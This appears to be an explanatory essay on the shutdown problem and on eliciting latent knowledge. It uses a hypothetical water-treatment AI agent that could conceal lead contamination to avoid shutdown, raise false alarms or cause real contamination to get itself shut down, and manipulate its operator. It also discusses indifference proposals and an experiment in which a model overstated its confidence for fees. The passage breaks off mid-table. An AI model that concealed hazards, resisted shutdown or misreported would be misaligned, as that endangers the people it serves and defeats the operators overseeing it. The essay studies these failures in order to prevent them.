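# Eliciting latent knowledge as a safeguard against AI systems that misreport hazards to avoid or trigger their own shutdown

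## Hazard reports, shutdown decisions and what a model knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check for themselves. The problem especially matters for systems whose reports operators use to decide whether to keep them running. An accurate warning may lead the operator to shut such a system down. If the prospect of shutdown affects the system's behaviour, it may withhold the warning or give one it believes to be false.

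Suppose an AI agent runs a water treatment plant. It reads the sensors, sets the chemical doses and controls the valves, and every morning it sends the operator a report on whether anything in the plant or in its own conduct is dangerous. If the report is bad enough, the operator shuts the agent down and a human crew takes over. The operator can see the same sensor readings as the agent, but there are several hundred of them, and none measures lead. One week the agent's dosing schedule makes the water slightly acidic, and lead starts to dissolve out of old pipes in the town. The agent can infer this from a pattern across acidity, conductivity and flow, but the operator can't, and has only the morning report to rely on.

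Operators do halt AI systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to.

### Concealment and false alarm

The agent can misreport in two ways. In the week when the water contains lead, it can conceal the hazard by reporting none even though it believes the lead is there, which keeps it running. In an ordinary week, it can raise a false alarm by reporting lead when it believes the water is clean, and the operator responds by switching it off.

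Neither kind of misreport looks unusual to the operator. If the acidity meter has fouled and reads normal, the agent will believe that the water is clean and report so. This is an honest mistake, but the report reads the same as concealment would, and the same lead reaches the taps. If the agent finds the lead and correctly reports it, the operator shuts it down just as after a false alarm. If a tanker has spilled solvent into the river upstream, where no sensor can detect it, the report will omit the solvent because the agent never learned of it, and no technique for drawing out what a model knows would help. These cases differ in what the agent believed when it wrote the report, which the operator cannot tell from the report itself.

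### Policies, feedback and activations

An agent like this would most likely be a large language model with access to the plant's controls. In training, it learns a policy, which is the rule that turns its observations into actions and statements. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes this training. Developers first have the model predict the next word in a very large body of text, and after each guess they adjust its internal settings, called weights, to make the right word slightly more probable. Then people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answers they rate highly. Those ratings are one form of training feedback. For a plant agent, the feedback might be a score for clean water, low chemical costs and accurate reports, as far as the developers could tell which reports were accurate.

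When the model runs, it converts each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, which many layers of computation then alter in turn. These numbers are called activations. Because the weights stay the same from one morning to the next, any trace of this week's lead has to be in the activations, which change with every input.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this text, so it is the easiest place to look for a plan to conceal something. But it is not an exact record of the model's computation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it from Anthropic, in which the chain of thought did not always match a model's actual goals.

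A policy is existence-sensitive if its behaviour depends on its expectations about its own continued operation. To test for this at the plant, one could run the agent twice with the same readings, history and question, telling it in one run that it will be shut down if it reports lead and in the other that it will keep running whatever it reports. Let π(r | o, e) be the probability that the policy gives report r, given its observations o of the plant and its expectations e about what will happen to itself. The policy is existence-sensitive if changing e alone changes π.

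The term "existence-sensitive" describes behaviour and does not imply fear of death or any other feeling, just as a chess program can protect its king without being afraid. An existence-sensitive policy can be useful, for example when an agent writes better handover notes because it expects to stop tomorrow. Policies cause problems when they are shutdown-averse or shutdown-seeking, meaning that the agent prefers to keep running, or to be shut down, strongly enough to act on that preference. A shutdown-averse agent can conceal hazards to keep running, and a shutdown-seeking agent can raise false alarms to be shut down, at least when the operator acts on its reports.

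### Truthful answers and honest ones

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and as honest if it names the value that the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. For example, an agent that thinks there is an 80% chance of lead in the pipes is honest if it reports lead, even if there is none.

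| Lead in the water? | Agent believes | Agent reports | What this is | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lead | No hazard | Concealment | No | No |
| No | No lead | Lead | False alarm | No | No |
| Yes | Lead | Lead | Honest alarm | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No lead | No hazard | Honest mistake | No | Yes |
| No | Lead | No hazard | Concealment that happens to be right | Yes | No |

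An agent can give a true report while trying to deceive the operator. If a faulty meter leads it to believe that clean water is contaminated with lead, it may hide this belief and report that the water is clean. A laboratory test of the water that week would confirm the report and would not detect the dishonesty.

Honest mistakes have two sources, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with football referees. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and occasionally repeats their errors. Another wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes and overrules a correct call. At the plant, the first referee is like an agent with a fouled meter, and the second is like an agent that distrusts a working one. Better instruments would fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires an agent with a better model of the plant.

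Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if an agent's observations are enough to determine the right answer, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always correct, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. This is encouraging for very capable agents, but the condition on observations is hard to meet. In the example of the solvent in the river, the observations are not enough, so even a very capable agent would honestly but wrongly answer that there are probably no solvents.

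Defining honesty as reporting one's best guess is awkward for hazards. An agent that puts the chance of lead in a water supply at 40% is honest under this definition when it reports no lead, but few operators would want that answer. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question can also be a request for a probability, and that the definition of honesty would then have to change. For a water supply, it seems better to ask for the probability.

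Developers cannot directly reward honesty in training, because they would have to see the agent's beliefs to know when to give the reward. They can reward true answers where they can check them, and an agent seeking the reward then does best by giving its honest best guess. They cannot directly reward either honesty or true answers about the lead, because the operator cannot observe it.

### Whether a model believes anything

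Eliciting a model's knowledge of hazards assumes that the model has beliefs, which some researchers deny. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model does not really know anything, because its basic function is to predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, and in the process humans came to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise predict text partly by tracking which statements are true.

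The reply shows only that machine belief is possible. To say when a model actually has something like it, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions on an internal state:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: "there is lead in the water" and "there is no lead in the water" come out with opposite values, and rewording a claim makes no difference.
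- Uniformity: the same internal code for truth serves for lead, worn pumps and the capital of France.
- Use: the state helps to determine what the model outputs.

A state can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that models may have no states that meet them, and think that talk of belief would then not be very useful.

Belief in the ordinary sense requires a mind, and whether AI systems have minds is highly controversial. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) avoids this dispute by starting from the less controversial claim that AI systems have goals and models of the world. Even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Chalmers calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. They help explain what a system does, as beliefs and desires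 do, but attributing them does not imply an inner life. Chalmers also warns that the presence of an idea in a system does not show that the system believes it. Activity representing "lead in the water" might be a belief that lead is there or a supposition the agent makes while comparing dosing schedules. A report of no lead would be dishonest only if the agent believed lead was there.

A modest sense of "know" is enough for hazard reports. A model believes that there is lead in the water if it has an internal state that tracks the presence of lead and guides what the model does. It knows this if the state is also correct. Neither requires consciousness. Tracking and guiding correspond to what Chalmers calls information and use, the two principles that many philosophical theories of mental content draw on.

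Researchers can test for both. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello. They found activations that matched the state of the board. When they changed the pattern for a black tile on one square to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited the altered board. At the plant, researchers might be able to see that an internal state guides the agent's behavior without changing any activations. If the agent reports clean water while quietly raising the dose of an additive whose only purpose is to keep lead in the pipes, its actions are strong evidence against its report.

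### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Whether knowledge is latent depends on who is asking. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human. Both have all the data, but the human cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone may have much better guesses about the shapes and distances of objects. The plant's operator is in the same position as the human.

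What a model says can also fall short of what it computes, even without scheming. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Inside-Out*. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of answer pairs, one right and one wrong, in which the right answer scores higher. They scored the same answers externally, using the probabilities the model gave to producing or endorsing them, and internally, using a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. They tested three open models on about 1,700 questions each, such as who wrote a certain book. The internal score always showed more knowledge, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

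These models had no motive to hide an author's name, so even an agent with good intentions may not tell its operator everything it has worked out. It is less clear how far the result applies to the lead. The models were small, the questions were trivia, and the researchers trained their classifier on correct answers, which nobody at the plant has. Ranking answers well also shows only the tracking half of knowledge, and Gekhman and colleagues did not show that the models used the information for anything.

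### Measuring a lie detector

In this section, a report is a lie if the agent believes it is false, whether it conceals a hazard or raises a false alarm. Any method for detecting lies will miss some and flag some honest reports. Two measures of its accuracy are the share of lies it catches and its false positive rate, which is the fraction of honest reports it flags. A false positive is different from a false alarm, which is a lie that the method should flag.

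Suppose the agent files 1,000 reports, a little under three years' worth, of which 20 are lies. A detector flags 16 of the lies and 98 of the 980 honest reports. It has caught 80% of the lies at a false positive rate of 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest reports cleared:

(0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85

Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because 98% of the reports are honest. A detector that labeled every report honest would have 98% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

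Even the 0.85 figure makes the detector look more useful to an operator than it is. Only 16 of its 114 flags, about one in seven, mark a lie. The operator can require stronger evidence for a flag, so that fewer than 98 honest reports are flagged, but then more than four lies are likely to get through.

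## Why a policy that cares about shutdown may hide or invent hazards

An agent that wants to avoid shutdown gains by hiding hazards, and one that wants to be shut down gains by raising false alarms, but only if the agent's preference outweighs what it loses by lying. Researchers worked out this logic more than a decade ago for an agent with a shutdown button.

### A model with a shutdown button

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) split the situation into three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent, having seen which, acts again. At the water plant, the agent's first action is the morning report. The operator then decides whether to shut the agent down, and the agent either stops or keeps running the plant.

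Every outcome has a number, called its utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility. If nobody presses the button, utility measures how well the agent does its ordinary job. If somebody presses it, the agent gets a payoff c for shutting down and a lower one for doing anything else.

This agent obeys shutdown orders, because once the operator has pressed the button, shutting down is the best option it has left. The trouble comes a step earlier, when the agent can still influence whether the operator presses. At that point it compares c with the value of its job, so the size of c matters. Soares and colleagues prove two theorems about this comparison:

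- Theorem 1: Suppose an action makes a press less likely, but the agent does its job slightly worse if it takes that action. If c is low enough, the agent prefers the action anyway.
- Theorem 2: Suppose an action makes a press more likely, again at some cost to the job. If c is high enough, the agent prefers that action.

Soares and colleagues note that an agent could cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button physically or by deceiving the programmers. They also point out that an action can fit these descriptions without being manipulative. For example, the plant agent might take extra water samples to support a true all-clear. This takes effort and makes shutdown less likely, but nobody would object to it.

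The proof of Theorem 1 gives a formula for "low enough". Let V be the value of the job after the agent's default action, and k the cost of the manipulative one. Let p be the chance that the agent keeps running after the default action, and d the amount by which manipulation raises that chance. Manipulating gives the agent an extra chance d of getting V − k instead of c. It also costs the agent k in the cases where it would have kept running anyway, so it pays when

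d × (V − k − c) > p × k

which is the same as

c < V − k − (p × k) / d

### The range in which the plant agent is honest

Suppose continued operation is worth 10 to the plant agent after an honest report and 9 after a false one, perhaps because keeping later records consistent with the lie takes effort. Shutdown is worth c. The operator shuts the agent down with probability 0.9 after a report of lead and 0.1 after an all-clear, since operators sometimes have other reasons to stop a system.

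| Lead in the water? | Agent reports | Chance of shutdown | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lead (honest) | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9c = 1 + 0.9c |
| Yes | No hazard (concealment) | 0.1 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c |
| No | No hazard (honest) | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1c = 9 + 0.1c |
| No | Lead (false alarm) | 0.9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c |

In a week with lead, the agent does better by concealing it when 8.1 + 0.1c is more than 1 + 0.9c, that is, when c is below 8.875. The formula from Theorem 1 gives the same threshold: 9 − (0.1 × 1) / 0.8 = 8.875. In a week without lead, the agent does better by raising a false alarm when 0.9 + 0.9c is more than 9 + 0.1c, that is, when c is above 10.125. The agent reports honestly in both kinds of week only if c is between 8.875 and 10.125.

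An agent outside this range can still be honest most of the time. With c at 5, it conceals lead whenever there is any, but it has no reason to lie in a clean week. If lead turns up one week a year, the operator will see about 51 honest weekly reports for every concealment, and even a long record of accurate all-clears will be weak evidence of what the agent would do in a week with lead.

The range extends further below 10 than above it because the agent bears the penalty for a lie only if it keeps running, which it usually does after concealing a hazard but not after raising a false alarm. For the same reason, increasing the penalty deters concealment much more than false alarms. If continued operation were worth only 6 after a lie, concealment would benefit the agent only when c was below 5.5, but false alarms would still benefit it from 10.5 upwards.

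If lying doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, the range disappears. Continued operation is worth 10 after any report, so the agent gains by concealing a hazard whenever c is below 10 and by raising a false alarm whenever c is above 10. When c is exactly 10, the agent has no reason to lie, but it has no reason to be honest either, because every report has the same expected value. Soares and colleagues note that, in general, the less manipulation reduces the agent's payoff, the closer the shutdown payoff has to be to the balancing value.

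This is a problem for language models, which can write a false sentence about as easily as a true one. Any deterrent to lying would have to come from somewhere else, such as a trained aversion to it or a risk of detection. *Private Languages* (2026) credits the economist Kartik with showing in 2009 that deterrents to lying can make communication more informative.

Soares and colleagues are skeptical of simply adding a penalty for deception. If the agent still gains by misleading its programmers, they argue, the penalty gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare such a penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. The plant agent might avoid the word "lead" and send the operator several hundred accurate readings, each correctly marked as within its normal limits, and the operator would still miss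 the lead.

### Changing values and changing operators

Even a well-chosen c can stop working if the value of the job changes. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is indifferent to shutdown until it wins the lottery, which gives it much more to lose. Suppose that c is 9.5, inside the honest range, and the town then puts a second plant under the agent's control, so that continued operation is worth 12 after an honest report and 11 after a lie. The honest range becomes 10.875 to 12.125, and the agent starts concealing hazards. If the value of the job instead falls to 8 after an honest report and 7 after a lie, the range becomes 6.875 to 8.125, and the agent starts raising false alarms. One proposed remedy, utility indifference, is to adjust the shutdown payoff automatically so that it always matches the value of the job.

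The agent's incentive to lie also depends on how the operator reacts to its reports. Suppose the operator becomes wary of the agent and shuts it down 60% of the time after a report of lead and 40% of the time after an all-clear. With the original values of 10 and 9, the agent is honest whenever c is between 7 and 12, a much wider range than before. If the chance of shutdown were the same after either report, the agent would gain nothing by lying at any value of c, but the operator would be ignoring the reports. The agent can gain more by lying when the operator relies more on its reports.

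The plant example holds the operator's reactions fixed, but a real operator who suspected concealment would adjust, and the agent might adjust in turn. Economists study such situations as games between an informed sender and an uninformed receiver. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that the sender's messages carry less information as the two players' interests diverge, and eventually carry none.

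*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyzes a case in which the sender is an AI agent. The agent earns a fee for each task a user gives it, and before each task it tells the user how confident it is of success. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest, and can stop using it if it does badly. The paper proves that when the game lasts two rounds, honest reporting is never an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behavior in which neither side would gain by changing what it does. If the user assumed the agent was honest, a failure after a confident report would look like an honest mistake, so the agent could bluff without damaging its reputation. The plant's operator has the same difficulty, since if lead turns up after an all-clear, a fouled meter might have missed it.

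Arghal and colleagues also had a language model play the agent and gave it its true probability of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The model was playing for fees, so the experiment shows that it misreported in response to an incentive, not that it cared about shutdown.

### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Soares and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, which real AI systems may not do. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, derives similar results for a wider class of agents. Thornley's agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it prefers the outcome in which somebody presses it, it will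 reliably try to cause that. The proof requires six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
- It thinks at least one step ahead when choosing what to do.
- It does not care how probability is divided between outcomes that it ranks equally.
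- It does not care whether it has tried to influence the button, only what happens as a result.

Most of these would be hard to give up in a useful agent. An agent that couldn't think a step ahead, for example, would be bad at almost any job. The last condition looks easiest to break, since developers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent can interfere in many ways, including hiding behavior that people wouldn't like and using misleading arguments to talk them out of a shutdown. Training against some of these might teach it to avoid only those, or leave it with an aversion too weak to hold when the stakes are high. Nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule out either outcome.

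An agent with no preference about the button would escape the result, but Thornley argues that useful agents will usually have one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and that for runs of the same length it always prefers more facts to fewer. Take six short runs in which it discovers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts before shutdown, and six long runs with the same numbers. If the agent ranks the short run with 3 facts equal to the long run with 2, it must prefer the long run with 3 facts to the short run with 3. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one, at most 6 are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it stops. The argument assumes, as before, that the agent's preferences are transitive and independent of other options. It also assumes that they are complete, meaning that for any two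 options the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally.

The first of these results concerns interference that involves no loss to the agent. Thornley also proves that an agent will sometimes accept a loss in order to interfere, if its preferences are again complete, transitive and independent of other options, and two further conditions hold. The agent must care only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes, and it must be patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now for more later. For example, a fact-finding agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first may give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown in the second period. More patient agents will accept larger losses. This is a problem for safety because an agent has to be patient to be good at long tasks.

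The agent at the plant would not need much patience, because it has to write the report anyway and can influence the operator by changing what it says. A small penalty for lying may still not deter it, because the earlier result shows that an agent may accept a loss to influence whether it is shut down.

### How much the theorems establish

Thornley's theorems concern agents that have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. They do not show how strong that preference will be compared with the agent's other preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this leaves a large gap in the case for catastrophic risk. Thorstad challenges the claim that it is hard to build a capable agent that will let people shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to human extinction or something comparably bad.

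Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once its owner asks it to drop it, it prefers to drop it. Thornley's theorem covers only the preferences an agent has without such a request, because nobody in the model asks the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. Thorstad adds a step in which a person can ask. The request gives the agent evidence that continuing may be dangerous, which may be enough to make it prefer shutdown. And if the agent cares about what people want, it will no longer be indifferent to interfering with the button, so one of Thornley's six conditions fails. Thorstad argues that getting from here to a catastrophe requires a further assumption, which needs its own defense, that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even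 when people state them emphatically.

Thorstad also criticizes Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's argument that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown. In their 2023 model, training determines what an agent does in situations it has encountered, and every goal that fits this behavior is equally likely. They then construct a new situation in which the agent can shut down or move to other states, including ones it can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, most of these goals favor staying on.

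Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and current models also apply what they have learned to new cases. This seems right, and it undermines the conclusion that training in general is likely to produce shutdown-aversion. The argument is less reassuring about hazards that developers can't check, because developers can't give the model reliable examples of honest reports on those hazards.

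The reply about requests also has limited force at the plant. The operator doesn't know about the lead, so whether they request a shutdown depends on what the agent reports. Thorstad deliberately sets aside the requirement that agents not deceive their programmers, and concealing a hazard violates that requirement.

The operator could ask the agent in advance to report any lead, even if the report leads to its shutdown. An agent that cared about the operator's wishes, or about the town, would then have a reason to be honest. Suppose it cared enough that in a week with lead, continued operation was worth only 6 to it, or 5 after a lie. The agent would then do better by concealing the lead only when c was below 4.875, instead of 8.875. How much the request helps depends on how much the agent cares, which the operator can't tell from the report.

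Thornley requires that a safe agent not try to get the shutdown button pressed. Thorstad drops this requirement, on the grounds that it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The plant agent does something similar whenever it honestly reports lead, which raises the chance of shutdown from 0.1 to 0.9. An agent that avoided all influence on the operator's decision could not warn the operator, so the operator needs an agent that influences the decision only through honest reports.

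### Agents that aim at shutdown

Shutdown-aversion gets more attention than shutdown-seeking because an agent can do most jobs better if it keeps running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But an agent can also prefer shutdown. In 2016, Martin, Everitt and Hutter linked shutdown-seeking to rewards that are always negative. If every day of operation brings a penalty and shutdown ends the penalties, the agent does best by stopping early.

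Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately building AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown. Developers would block it from shutting down until it had done something useful. For instance, they might lock its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer it access in return for work. An AI that couldn't break the code would do the work, while one that had learned to hack would open the safe and turn itself off. The goal would thus act as a tripwire, leading the AI to shut itself down if it developed dangerous abilities.

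Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal like human flourishing, and that it gives the AI less reason to keep gathering resources after it succeeds. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might keep counting them forever to be sure, but one that has shut down can't do anything more.

The main objection comes from Theorem 2. Such an AI has a very high c by design, so it has a strong incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson consider that this manipulation might harm people, or that people might shut the AI down so often that it never does any useful work. At the plant, the simplest manipulation would be a false alarm.

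The agent might also create a real hazard, which would be worse than lying about one. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot press its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. The plant agent could make the water more acidic until lead dissolved, then report the lead. The report would be true and honest, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it. To catch the agent, someone would have to ask about its own conduct, such as why it had changed the dosing schedule.

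Goldstein and Robinson reply that manipulation shows that the developers designed the obstacles badly, and that they can fix them and try again because the AI has only shut itself down. They imagine an AI that is meant to make cute pictures of animals but makes disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. Developers could shut the next version down slowly, cutting its computing power until it is barely running and can no longer manipulate anyone. It might then find that doing the work is a better way to reach its goal. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AI only during development, to test whether the process is safe, and deploying systems with other goals, though they acknowledge that the deployed systems would lack the tripwire. They think a critic would have to show that no set of obstacles could work in order to refute the proposal.

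Trying again is reasonable when developers can see what went wrong and little harm has been done. Disturbing pictures meet both conditions. A false alarm about lead might too, since a laboratory can test the water, but developers would learn nothing from a false alarm that nobody can check. If the agent had contaminated the water to get itself shut down, trying again would not undo the harm to the people who drank it.

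A further problem with slow shutdown is that the operator can't tell a false alarm from an honest one, and applying it to every alarm would make honest alarms less attractive to the agent too. If the agent could earn a fast shutdown with a year of clean reports, it would have a reason to conceal any lead that turned up during that year. A shutdown-seeking agent would then hide hazards, just as a shutdown-averse one does.

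*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the proposal further, with an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is to do useful work. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which restrict what it can do. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any AI with a dangerous ability can escape it and reach an off switch. To deal with manipulation, developers could add puzzles about what other people are thinking and open the inner sandbox when the AI solves them. These puzzles should be easier than manipulating a person, so that the AI would reach the switch before it became dangerous.

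Conitzer sketches a proof that this would work, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Developers must anticipate every dangerous ability and provide an easier way out for each. They must test AI systems in small enough steps to catch one that can escape the inner sandbox but isn't yet dangerous. That system must immediately shut itself down, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer warns that the approach should not give people false confidence.

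The first of these assumptions would be especially hard to defend for an agent that files hazard reports. The plant agent doesn't need a sophisticated understanding of people to get itself shut down. It only has to report lead, since the operator acts on nine out of ten such reports. The operator could make false alarms less effective by acting on fewer reports, but would then also ignore more of the honest ones.

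## Neutral and well-meaning agents, and what the operator still needs to know

An agent that didn't care whether the operator shut it down would have no reason to hide a hazard to stay on, or to invent one to get itself shut down. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such an agent. These proposals remove much of the incentive to lie, but the agent may still have no reason to tell the operator about a hazard such as lead in the water.

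### Making shutdown and operation worth the same

The first proposal was utility indifference, the automatic adjustment of the shutdown payoff, which Stuart Armstrong devised. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent takes an action a, such as sending its morning report, and its utility then depends on the button:

- If nobody presses it, utility is U_N, the value of the agent's normal job.
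- If somebody presses it, utility is U_S + f(a). U_S rewards the agent for shutting down properly, and f(a) is a correcting term.

The correcting term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E[U_N | no press, a] is the average value of the job over the cases in which the agent does a and nobody presses the button. Adding it compensates the agent for the value it would have got by continuing the job, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting E[U_S | press, a] cancels the value the agent expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

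At the water plant, continued operation was worth 10 to the agent after an honest report and 9 after a false one. The correcting term gives shutdown the same values, so the agent expects 10 from honesty and 9 from lying, however the operator reacts. It therefore reports honestly in weeks with and without lead. Developers no longer have to find a shutdown payoff inside a narrow range. However, an agent that loses nothing by lying still has no reason to prefer the true report.

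The formula also has a flaw. The correcting term is calculated only from cases in which nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence which cases those are. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news" and illustrate it with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it can also build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the toss is worth 10, so the correcting term raises the value of shutdown to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

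A plant agent could do the same thing with false alarms. Say that the river is clear in half of all weeks, when the agent's work is worth 10, and muddy in the other half, when treatment is expensive and the work is worth only 2. There is no lead in either case. If the agent always reports honestly, the operator shuts it down 10% of the time in clear and muddy weeks alike. The weeks without a shutdown are then half clear and half muddy, and the agent expects 6. Now suppose that, before it knows what the river will do, the agent installs a script that reports lead whenever the water is muddy. The operator shuts it down after 90% of those reports, so nine out of ten weeks without a shutdown are clear ones:

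0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

Taking a point off for each false report would only lower this to 9.1.

The agent has to set this up in advance. Once the river is muddy, a correcting term that is kept up to date will already have fallen to match the bad week, so the agent gains nothing from a false alarm. But if developers computed the correcting term as an average over many weeks, training could produce the same pattern without a script, because a policy of raising alarms in bad weeks would improve that average.

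The same flaw can encourage concealment. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent also gains by removing anything that causes the shutdown button to be pressed after good news. If the acidic water comes from a cheap dosing schedule, the weeks with lead may be the ones in which the agent's work otherwise goes best. An honest report would cause a shutdown in those weeks, so the agent would do better with a policy of not reporting the lead.

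### Treating the operator's decision as fixed

Soares and colleagues suggested that a different kind of reasoning might fix this, and Jessica Taylor worked out a version in 2016. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call it causal indifference and write the agent's goal as maximizing

E[R_N | do(no shutdown request)] + E[R_S | do(shutdown request)]

R_N is the reward for the normal job and R_S the reward for shutting down. The "do" means the agent imagines someone fixing the human's decision by hand while everything else stays the same. In the coin example, the agent imagines that the button stays unpressed whatever the coin shows. Heads and tails remain equally likely, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm. At the plant, the agent expects 6 without the script. With the script it also expects 6, or 5.5 if it loses a point for each false report.

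Another advantage of causal indifference is that the agent will accept some loss to make sure that the programs and machines it sets up will stop when somebody presses the button, because half of its goal concerns a world in which the human has asked it to stop. A utility-indifferent agent won't accept even a tiny loss to do this.

However, Carey and Everitt find that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep the human properly informed. An accurate report is valuable because it helps the operator decide well, but this agent plans as if the decision were already made, which is also why it no longer raises false alarms. If confirming the lead and writing it up would take computing time worth 0.1 to the agent's ordinary work, the agent will skip it and send the usual all-clear. The operator is then as badly informed as if the agent were trying to avoid shutdown.

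Carey and Everitt give an example in which the human does worse still. An AI system can manipulate a human who is equally likely to want it shut down or left running. The human always makes the right request unless the system manipulates them, in which case they sometimes fail to ask for a shutdown they want. The system gets a small reward for manipulation, and both utility indifference and causal indifference lead it to manipulate the human. The human's average payoff is then −1/4, whereas shutting the system down at the start would have given 0.

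They also prove that causal indifference can be safe, but the proof assumes that an indifferent agent's best policy leaves the human able to ask for shutdown when they should. For an agent that files hazard reports, this comes close to assuming that the reports are honest.

### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Thornley's earlier argument that useful agents will usually care when they stop assumes that their preferences are complete. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, specifically "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. Such an agent might prefer a month of clean water to a month of dirty water, but it would have no preference between any one-month life and any two-month life.

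In Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. People sometimes have incomplete preferences in this sense. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet always take mint chocolate chip over plain mint. No set of scores for the three flavors can produce this pattern. A person would start choosing reliably if one option improved enough, but a POST agent keeps choosing at random between lives of different lengths however much better one of them becomes.

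To train such agents, developers reduce the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, and stop it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied this method to language models and to agents that collect coins on a grid and can step on a button to make the game longer. Thorstad reports that the grid agents scored close to the maximum both for neutrality about length and for collecting coins in the time available. These agents don't report anything to an operator, so their scores are evidence about at most half of the plant's problem.

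Thornley argues that an agent can choose at random between a short life and a long one without resisting shutdown half the time, because a competent agent never gets to choose a length outright. Resisting might give it a 99% chance of a long life and allowing shutdown a 1% chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. The agent can only shift the odds, and an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one more likely. Similarly, a customer with no preference among ice cream flavors wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel that a shop spins to pick one.

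Thornley calls the resulting property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between trajectory lengths. For example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow shutdown, or it can resist by sacrificing one paperclip, which makes a second period of operation much more likely.

| Action | Paperclips if it stops after one period | Paperclips if it stops after two | Expected total |
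|---|---|---|---|
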